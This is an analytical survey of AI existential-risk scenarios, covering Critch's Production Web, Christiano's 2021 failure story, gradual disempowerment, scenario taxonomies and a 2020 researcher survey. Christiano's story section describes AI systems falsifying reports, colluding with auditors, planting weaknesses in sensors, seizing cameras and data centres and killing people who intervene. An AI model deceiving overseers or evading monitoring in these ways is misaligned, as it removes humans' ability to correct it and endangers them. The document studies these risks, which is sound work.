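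Christiano asked why the efficiency-minded group would win, when people with other values could copy its methods and keep their own aims. He also doubted that the two groups would cooperate. For example, an American company that gave its discoveries to Chinese competitors would earn less than one that sold them, so competition would weed out companies that gave them away. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices if both gained. That is true, but companies with any values could make the same agreement. Critch never gave a convincing reason why production departments in rival countries should find it easier to cooperate than their governments do.

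Carl Shulman thought that governments would intervene. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together had an annual output of more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than impending human extinction. If each leader had an AI adviser good enough not to lie about such a threat, it would tell them that they and everyone else were going to die. A few governments could then force a slowdown, and their lead over everybody else was large enough to allow one. He compared this to avoiding nuclear war and thought it would be much easier than cooperating on climate change. He allowed that it might fail if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

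Critch saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would enter a race this century and gradually give up control over their technology until humanity went extinct. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. Shulman thought that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but that they probably wouldn't. He also saw a substantial chance of a rebellion by AI systems from several companies or countries. But he argued that most of the danger would disappear if each system were reasonably well aligned with its own user.

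One participant challenged this with another flash war scenario, in which leaders hand over military decisions to AI systems that are trying to help them but are bad at bargaining. The systems sincerely recommend irrevocable threats, the leaders agree, and the threats lead to a war that nobody wanted. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough to be given such control should be able to forecast the war. The participant was less sure, because leaders who see a system succeed at many tasks may wrongly assume that it is good at this one too, much as governments have trusted overconfident generals. This is the clearest exception to Shulman's argument, because every system is trying to do what its user wants. But it requires a serious misjudgement at a critical moment, whereas the Production Web is supposed to follow from ordinary business decisions.

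### Christiano's version of the collapse

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, most of which he had written months earlier. It resembles the Production Web in many ways. AI systems run factories, choose investments, design weapons and build better AI systems. The economy grows extremely fast, people live in beautiful new homes, and few of them understand what most of the new factories are for. AIs tell anyone who wants to stop, probably correctly, that a country that stops alone will become militarily irrelevant.

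Since people can't follow the machines' reasoning, they judge decisions by their results. There are some early failures. An investment adviser puts a client's money into a fraudulent fund that looks profitable. A factory conspires with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In a military exercise, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from it still sound cheerful.

Society responds to these failures sensibly. Developers penalise systems for fraud that comes to light later, add more cameras and sensors, and appoint auditors to check other auditors. When criminals start using drones for theft and kidnapping, new rules make each attack traceable to someone who has to pay for it. These measures work, but other AI systems design and run them, and after a while no human understands them. People still train watchdogs to look for danger, but some always find it, others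 never do, and nobody can tell a real warning from a false one.

The systems have learned to make sure nothing ever looks wrong. Eventually, taking over the sensors becomes a more reliable way to do this than keeping people safe. The systems break into the cameras, seize the data centres, and fill the records with good news forever. They stop or kill humans who try to intervene.

This story leaves out most of Part II of *What failure looks like*. Its systems pursue what training rewarded, which is results that people will approve of, rather than influence for some hidden purpose of their own. The "outer" in the title refers to the gap between what training rewarded and what people want. Christiano considered the absence of other goals one of the least realistic parts of the story, and thought systems with such goals would probably turn on humans somewhat earlier.

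Critch asked whether the individual machines were misaligned or only the economy as a whole. Christiano answered that every machine was misaligned. The investment adviser could foresee that its client would be unhappy to discover the fraud, and the systems that installed the sensors deliberately left weaknesses in them. He said this was not a case of machines trying to help people and failing because of how they interacted.

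When a reader asked why the machines never fought each other, Christiano said that they competed all the time, but mostly in ordinary ways, as the marketing systems of two hamburger chains might compete for customers. He saw no need for them to fight over the cameras, because a world in which every camera showed good news would satisfy nearly all of them. Another reader asked why an inspection system would not expose the plan to earn a reward. Christiano answered that it could do so only if humans could recognise the plan as bad once someone had pointed it out. By that stage, the plan might depend on machines that no human could understand.

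Christiano thought things would probably turn out better than in his story. In it, he made alignment harder and society more competent than he expected them to be. He also expected future people to have much more time, measured in progress made, to solve these problems. The story's main events take about three years, and he thought a slower transition would make it considerably less frightening.

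Christiano's story shows how constant vigilance might fail. In it, society does almost everything Critch would have asked. It regulates, signs treaties, monitors its companies and corrects their mistakes, but this only postpones the disaster. Governments could still have prevented it by agreeing to stop while people understood enough to shut the machines down. Rohin Shah summarised both stories for his newsletter. He thought, and Critch agreed, that each story depends on failures of both alignment and coordination, and that fixing either failure would make both stories implausible.

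The remaining disagreement was largely about where new researchers should work. Critch expected technology companies to fund alignment anyway, because they want their products to follow instructions. But he worried that they would stop once a system was reliable enough to give its owner an advantage, which may be far less reliable than humanity needs. He therefore wanted more people to study bargaining and cooperation. Christiano replied that the companies in Critch's story try hard to align their systems and fail, so more work on alignment would directly help. Shah leaned towards Christiano on technical research but thought a researcher's own interests mattered more than the difference between the two.

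Christiano explained the cause of the Production Web better than Critch did. Unless AI systems disregard their owners' wishes, Critch's story doesn't explain how very efficient companies would lead to their shareholders' deaths. But Critch was right that competition helps determine how much misalignment people will tolerate. An account that omits competition can't explain why people would hand so much power to systems they don't understand.

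### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and co-authors, including Critch's former collaborator David Krueger, developed the idea further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that many small improvements in AI could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover. People influence these institutions partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly by being needed. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to treat people tolerably well.

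If AI does the work, that reason weakens. For example, a government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages has to listen to workers, because a general strike would bankrupt it within months. If most of its revenue later comes from a few automated companies, a strike costs it little, and the companies have more bargaining power than voters. The companies may also pay for the media that shape how people vote. So when people lose influence in one part of society, they can become more likely to lose it in others.

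Critch's critics had asked how shareholders could lose control of companies that were supposed to obey them. Kulveit and his co-authors supply some of what was missing from the Production Web. They start from the fact that most people's influence doesn't come from owning shares, so most people can lose it even while shareholders keep control. For shareholders to lose control as well, something else has to go wrong, which raises Christiano's question again.

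Shulman's objection also applies here. If people have honest AI advisers, the advisers could warn them about losing their influence while they still have enough votes to protect it. The warning would help only if voters acted on it before governments stopped depending on them. Shulman's argument was about leaders who face their own deaths, and it is less reassuring when leaders can expect to do well and only the rest of the population loses.

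### An advantage that no company holds alone

In the Production Web, the automated companies as a group have the advantage over all of humanity, including their own directors and shareholders. None of them has to defeat the others. Even in the fast version, the leading organisation makes a truce with its two rivals. In Christiano's story, too, a large number of competing systems have the advantage.

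AI systems gain control through competition. Companies hand decisions to them because slower companies lose business, and countries allow this because stricter countries fall behind. A sudden jump in capability speeds up the process, as in the story of the automated organisations, but Critch's slower versions end the same way without one.

People can reverse the process early on if enough companies or governments agree to slow down together. A company or country that slows down alone loses its place to another. Later, the companies' facilities are so well defended that humans cannot stop them even when everyone agrees that they must. The story doesn't say who built those defences or against whom. In the fast version, the organisations fortify themselves against one another, and the same fortifications keep humans out. So by the end of Critch's story, the machines can defeat any force humanity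 could send against them. This is a large part of what Bostrom meant by a decisive strategic advantage, although no single machine or company has one.

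## How researchers classified, surveyed and criticised the new scenarios

Christiano and Critch disagreed about what would cause a disaster, but both had moved far from Bostrom's scenario of a single system taking over. Since 2019 some of their colleagues had been asking whether the newer scenarios were still part of the same argument. The answer affects practical choices. Someone who fears a sudden takeover will want safety methods that work the first time, but treaties may matter more to someone who fears a war over AI.

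### What the newer arguments kept

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, compared the old case with the new ones. He wrote the essay at the Future of Humanity Institute and published it unrevised, acknowledging its flaws, because he was about to start another job. He found three features in *Superintelligence*: alignment is the source of the danger, AI capability makes a sudden jump, and an existential catastrophe is therefore likely. In his reading, the jump supported the claim that one system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and also explained why people could not solve alignment by trial and error and why a treacherous turn was likely.

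Christiano and Grace no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but argued that human values could still lose their influence over the future if misaligned systems spread gradually through the economy. Adamczewski noted that they did not seem to have decided whether this would count as an existential catastrophe. Other writers relied on neither a jump nor misalignment, and worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. He thought these dangers were rarely existential in scale, and found it unclear why they should be specific to AI rather than common to any powerful technology.

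Adamczewski also complained that nobody had stated the newer arguments, most of which were in a handful of blog posts, as fully as Bostrom had stated his in a book. He asked researchers to say which argument motivated them, so that donors could judge how much money the problem deserved and sceptics would know what to criticise.

Rohin Shah summarised the essay for his newsletter. He described the change, in different words, as a move from an advantage over rivals to an advantage over humanity.

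One reader doubted that many people had changed their minds. Some people in 2010 surely feared misuse most, but they were not yet part of the field. If a field of 20 members who all fear a takeover grows to 100, of whom 80 fear something else, its typical argument changes even though the original 20 believe what they always did. A comparison of published texts, like Adamczewski's, cannot rule this out. The same reader pointed out that worries about an AI arms race also often depend on a sudden jump in capability, because that is when being first matters most.

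### Was it only a loss of confidence?

The philosopher William MacAskill went further than Adamczewski, saying on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many of the most prominent people in the field no longer made Bostrom's arguments. Sammy Martin replied in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) that if the old and new arguments had little in common except their conclusion, this would suggest that a decade of work had left researchers almost as confused as before. Martin thought the change was much smaller, and that researchers had only become less confident that progress would be discontinuous.

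He defined discontinuous progress as a step up in AI's capability, or in how fast that capability grows. A continuous takeoff can still be extremely fast. Martin pointed out that the old argument about self-improvement covers what happens once a superhuman AI exists, but not what happens before. Christiano accepted that argument. He said in an interview that safety researchers roughly agreed that progress would already have exploded by the time AI reached human level, and mainly disagreed about the period before that. A jump also requires a threshold like the one in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison. Martin knew of no clear reason to expect one, though he found the question hard to judge.

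He supported his view with a thought experiment in which someone drops a superhuman AI into a world that contains no other AI. Christiano and Yudkowsky could both agree that it would improve itself. This shows that they shared a belief about intelligence, but the experiment excludes rivals, and their presence is a main difference between Christiano's stories and Bostrom's. Martin was right that the argument about self-improvement had survived, but MacAskill was also right that the catastrophe now needed a different explanation.

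Martin partly recognised this, writing that anyone highly confident of a jump should be almost as confident of a singleton, while under continuous progress a decisive strategic advantage needs some specific cause, such as a very large research programme. He gave Kokotajlo's secretive AI companies as an example.

He also explained that the distinction matters for safety research because some proposals have a weaker AI system supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. If each system can check one twice as capable as itself, ten steps cover a thousandfold increase, even if all ten take only a few weeks. But if capability rises tenfold in one step, the supervisor can't check its successor and the method fails.

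A reader questioned whether anyone could tell a jump from very fast continuous progress, since even a program taking over the universe in a millisecond could be called continuous. Martin answered that progress is continuous if it follows an existing trend, and that the distinction is more useful for making predictions than for understanding the past.

### Garfinkel's criticism

Ben Garfinkel, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, had supplied many of the ideas in Adamczewski's essay. In a 2020 interview on the same podcast, he argued that the classic case for catastrophe is considerably weaker without the jump. If AI improves gradually, people will encounter mild versions of each problem and can learn from them while mistakes are still recoverable.

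Garfinkel also questioned the idea that developers first make a system capable and then give it goals as a separate task. In machine learning, capabilities and goals develop together, so a system with badly wrong goals may be useless. Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot to leave no visible dirt, and it learns to sweep everything under the carpet. The company has to correct this before it can sell the robot. Garfinkel did not conclude that AI was safe, but he thought the arguments had received too little scrutiny given how many people had chosen their careers because of them.

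Shah had already answered part of this when he discussed Adamczewski. He agreed that people might notice misalignment early, but doubted that it would be easy to fix. A misaligned system may still be useful while its abilities are limited, because it is "aligned enough". The robot's owner may well keep it, since most of the floor is clean. Shah expected humanity to cope, but he said this expectation came mostly from a general faith in people's ability to deal with problems. He knew of no good specific account of why the failure would not happen or how people would fix it.

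Garfinkel could point to how engineers usually improve a technology, and Shah to reasons why that approach might fail, but neither could say how long repairs would keep working as AI systems became more capable.

### Seven scenarios

In 2021 Martin and Sam Clarke sorted the best-known scenarios in two linked posts. They defined an AI takeover as a situation in which "the most consequential decisions about the future get made by AI systems" whose goals are undesirable by human standards. It doesn't require violence, a single winner or a moment of conquest, so the gradual loss of control in Part I of *What failure looks like* counts as a takeover. The definition excludes wars between humans and deliberate misuse.

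Three variables were enough to tell the scenarios apart: whether capability jumps, whether one AI system or many take over, and how the systems come to have the wrong goals. In an outer alignment failure, training rewards the wrong thing, as in Christiano's 2021 story. In an inner alignment failure, the system learns a goal other than the one training rewards, as in Part II of *What failure looks like*. The last two columns of the table below summarise what Clarke and Martin's second post adds about each scenario.

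| Scenario | Jump? | AI systems in control | Alignment failure | Pressure to keep using AI | How well repairs work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's takeover | Yes | One | Outer or inner | Matters little after release | No time to try |
| Critch's automated organisations | Yes | Several | Outer | Enough for the first release | Perhaps well, but there is little time |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | No | Many | Outer | Quite strong | Moderately |
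| Christiano's 2021 story | No | Many | Outer | Quite strong, despite serious efforts at repair | Less well than in Part I |
| Critch's Production Web | No | Many | Outer | Very strong | For a while |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | No | Many | Inner | Strong | Badly |
| Kokotajlo's single winner | No | One | Outer or inner | A race for dominance | Not well enough to save the leading project |

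Only two of the seven end with a single AI system in control, and one of those two does without a jump.

Clarke and Martin ranked the three gradual outer failures by how far the training goal is from what people want. They compared the goal to a window through which an AI system sees the world. In Part I the window is wide and shows many statistics and human judgements. The easiest way to make everything in view look good may be to keep much of it good, and Clarke and Martin gave roughly even odds that the systems would leave some humans alone. In the Production Web the window shows only output, so the systems detect no problem when people run out of water.

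A system with a narrower goal also causes more visible accidents along the way, because it has less reason to avoid them. The worst goals should therefore alarm people earliest. Companies would carry on despite these warnings, as they do in stories like the Production Web, only if competition were extremely strong.

The classification depends on how one reads the original stories. Clarke and Martin treated the systems in Part I as capable agents that make plans, whereas Ngo had read Part I as a disaster without such agents. Clarke and Martin also linked Carlsmith's work only to Part II. Carlsmith replied that he meant his analysis to cover both fast and slow takeoffs, with one system or many, as long as the systems end up seeking power.

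### What has to replace the jump

In their second post, Clarke and Martin examined the social assumptions behind each scenario. In Bostrom's story, people have no time to respond. In a gradual story they have years, so the story needs a reason for them to respond badly. Clarke and Martin described gradual stories as replacing the assumption of very fast progress with social and economic assumptions.

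Suppose, hypothetically, that governments have a 50% chance each year of stopping a dangerous technology once they see accidents. A one-month takeover would finish before being stopped about 94% of the time, but a five-year takeover would do so only about 3% of the time. If commercial and military pressure cut the annual chance of a stop to 5%, the five-year takeover would finish 77% of the time.

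Clarke and Martin listed sources of pressure besides commercial and military competition. Shareholders who profit from the systems can afford to lobby against regulation, perhaps before the systems have done much work, because investors will already value the companies highly. The situation may also be unclear, with every published figure improving and no sign of misbehaviour.

Nuclear weapons and climate change are conflicting precedents for how the world might respond to danger from AI. Governments never came to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons, and Ngo had argued that an unprecedented danger should bring unprecedented support for stopping it. Carlsmith had pointed to climate change, where decades of warnings were not enough. Clarke and Martin thought the nuclear comparison fits best if a smaller disaster has already happened, harm quickly follows a bad decision, and everyone is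 sure of the danger in advance. Climate change is the better comparison if profits come early and the damage comes late and falls on other people. The gradual scenarios mostly fit the climate pattern, which makes them more plausible than they would seem from the nuclear comparison, but also means that a few clear, early accidents could make them less plausible.

AI is more dangerous when corrections work for a time and then fail than when they never work. Suppose a bank uses AI to approve loans. If every fault stays fixed once the auditors correct it, the bank eventually has a reliable system. If no correction works, the bank loses money and abandons the product. But corrections might work for ten years, while the bank hands over more and more decisions, until the system becomes able to anticipate the audit. Clarke and Martin expected alignment to follow this last pattern unless researchers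 found better training methods. This is the most useful answer to Garfinkel, because it explains how learning from small mistakes could make a large one more likely.

Like Hubinger, they thought patient AI systems might give few warnings. They added that the failures that did occur might weaken governments and public trust instead of prompting reform.

The scenarios also differ in how strong the AI must be. Bostrom's system starts with almost nothing, while the systems in the gradual scenarios already run factories. Clarke and Martin could not say how large an advantage a takeover requires. Economic reasoning suggests that it takes a substantial share of the world's resources. But Hitler had practically none in 1920, and within 20 years he had what Sotala would call a major strategic advantage. He gained it by taking over a party and then a state, so his example is better evidence that an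 AI could take power through existing institutions than that it could outgrow everyone else.

Clarke and Martin changed these assumptions to produce further stories. In one, an AI system wins through a single dangerous skill, much as Sotala had described in 2016. In another, a series of medium-sized disasters leaves society too weak to resist. In a third, military systems faithfully pursue their countries' goals but misjudge one another and start a war that nobody can stop, a danger close to the one Clifton had studied.

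### What safety researchers believed in 2020

In August 2020, while these discussions were going on, Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked 135 prominent researchers on AI safety and governance which scenarios they found likely. They had tested their questions in about ten practice sessions, according to *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) reports that 75 researchers (56%) replied.

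The respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". These are the median answers:

| Scenario | Median probability |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 10–12.5% |
| Influence-seeking systems fail catastrophically (*What failure looks like*, Part II) | 10–12.5% |
| AI systems pursue easily measured goals (*What failure looks like*, Part I) | 10–12.5% |
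| AI contributes to a war between humans | 10–12.5% |
| People deliberately misuse AI | 10–12.5% |
| Other | 20% |

Individual answers were far apart, so the similar medians don't show that respondents thought all the dangers were about equal. If three people each gave 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the others, every median would be 10%, although all three people were confident. The real survey was less extreme, but 64% of respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

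Scott Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full paper, reported more of its results in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The median respondent gave AI about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, with answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%. Respondents were slightly more concerned about dangers from their own field, so those in policy worried more about war and misuse. Alexander was surprised that war and misuse had not ranked clearly above a sudden superintelligence, since humans could do terrible things with AI before one existed. He concluded that concerns had become much more varied and that the field had no shared picture of what would go wrong.

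The best evidence that researchers changed their minds is that 69% of respondents said they now gave the single-system scenario a lower probability than in their first year in the field. The growth of the field therefore cannot fully explain the shift Adamczewski described. But the 69% figure relies on respondents' memory of their earlier views. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also warned that respondents might not have become more sceptical of a fast takeoff, and might only have come to think that some other disaster would happen first.

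The survey also cannot show whether respondents had come to doubt the rapid rise in Bostrom's scenario, the single winner, or both. Its option combined the two, so someone who expected a single winner after a slow takeoff would have had to choose "other". A respondent could therefore lower their estimate for this option after reading Christiano on takeoff speeds while still believing that one AI system would eventually defeat the rest. In 2020 the field was divided, and most of its members had moved away from the sudden version of a single-system takeover, but they may still have expected a single winner.

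The figures have other limits. Everyone in the sample worked on AI risk, and nearly half of those invited did not answer. Respondents were supposed to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour. This kept out some guesses, but it also meant that different people answered different questions. The scenarios also overlap. When one reader used the medians to estimate the value of various kinds of research, one of the survey's organisers replied that better cooperation, for example, could reduce the risk of both war and misalignment.

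The large share for "other" suggests that the list was far from complete, and most of the scenarios respondents described under that option had never appeared in public. But longer lists can become unwieldy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader who was mapping combinations of future conditions said that the method produced tens of millions of combinations without rankings of likelihood and impact.

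### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed a simpler division between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is one in which advanced AI causes an abrupt and overwhelming catastrophe. In the accumulative type, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecure infrastructure and economic disruption, gradually weaken society until it collapses after some shock.

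If five independent safeguards protect a country and each stops a given shock 90% of the time, the shock gets past all five once in 100,000 cases. If AI-related problems lower each safeguard's success rate to 70%, the shock gets through about once in 400 cases. No single loss looks fatal, and people who study only elections or only power stations might miss the combined danger.

"Decisive" here describes how the catastrophe happens, whereas in Bostrom's phrase it describes the strength of an advantage. A catastrophe can be decisive without any single system having a decisive advantage, as in Part II of *What failure looks like*, which builds up for years and then ends abruptly. An accumulative collapse may leave no AI system or human with an advantage, which also distinguishes it from gradual disempowerment.

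Kasirzadeh's division makes it easier for people who study present harms to talk to people who fear extinction, since present harms may contribute to extinction. It is harder to show that a collapse would become an existential catastrophe. Societies repair their institutions and have recovered from terrible wars, so an accumulative account needs to explain why this collapse would be permanent. In the takeover stories, there is no recovery because AI systems actively prevent it.

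### Dominance, extinction and replacement

*Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Alex Amadori and colleagues (2025), sorts experts by how they expect advanced AI to affect the world. According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise its opponents' defences easily. According to the extinction doctrine, humanity will probably lose control of superintelligent AI and die out or permanently lose power. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will automate a large share of human work without transforming or ending civilisation. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and that many experts hedge.

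The dominance doctrine centres on an advantage over rivals, usually held by a government or company. The extinction doctrine is about an advantage over humanity, and it covers both Bostrom's lone superintelligence and Critch's network of companies. This single category therefore largely hides the distinctions that researchers drew between 2017 and 2021 about the number of AI systems and the speed of takeoff. The two doctrines can also both be true. A country might build the first superintelligent AI, disarm all its opponents, and then find that it cannot control the AI.
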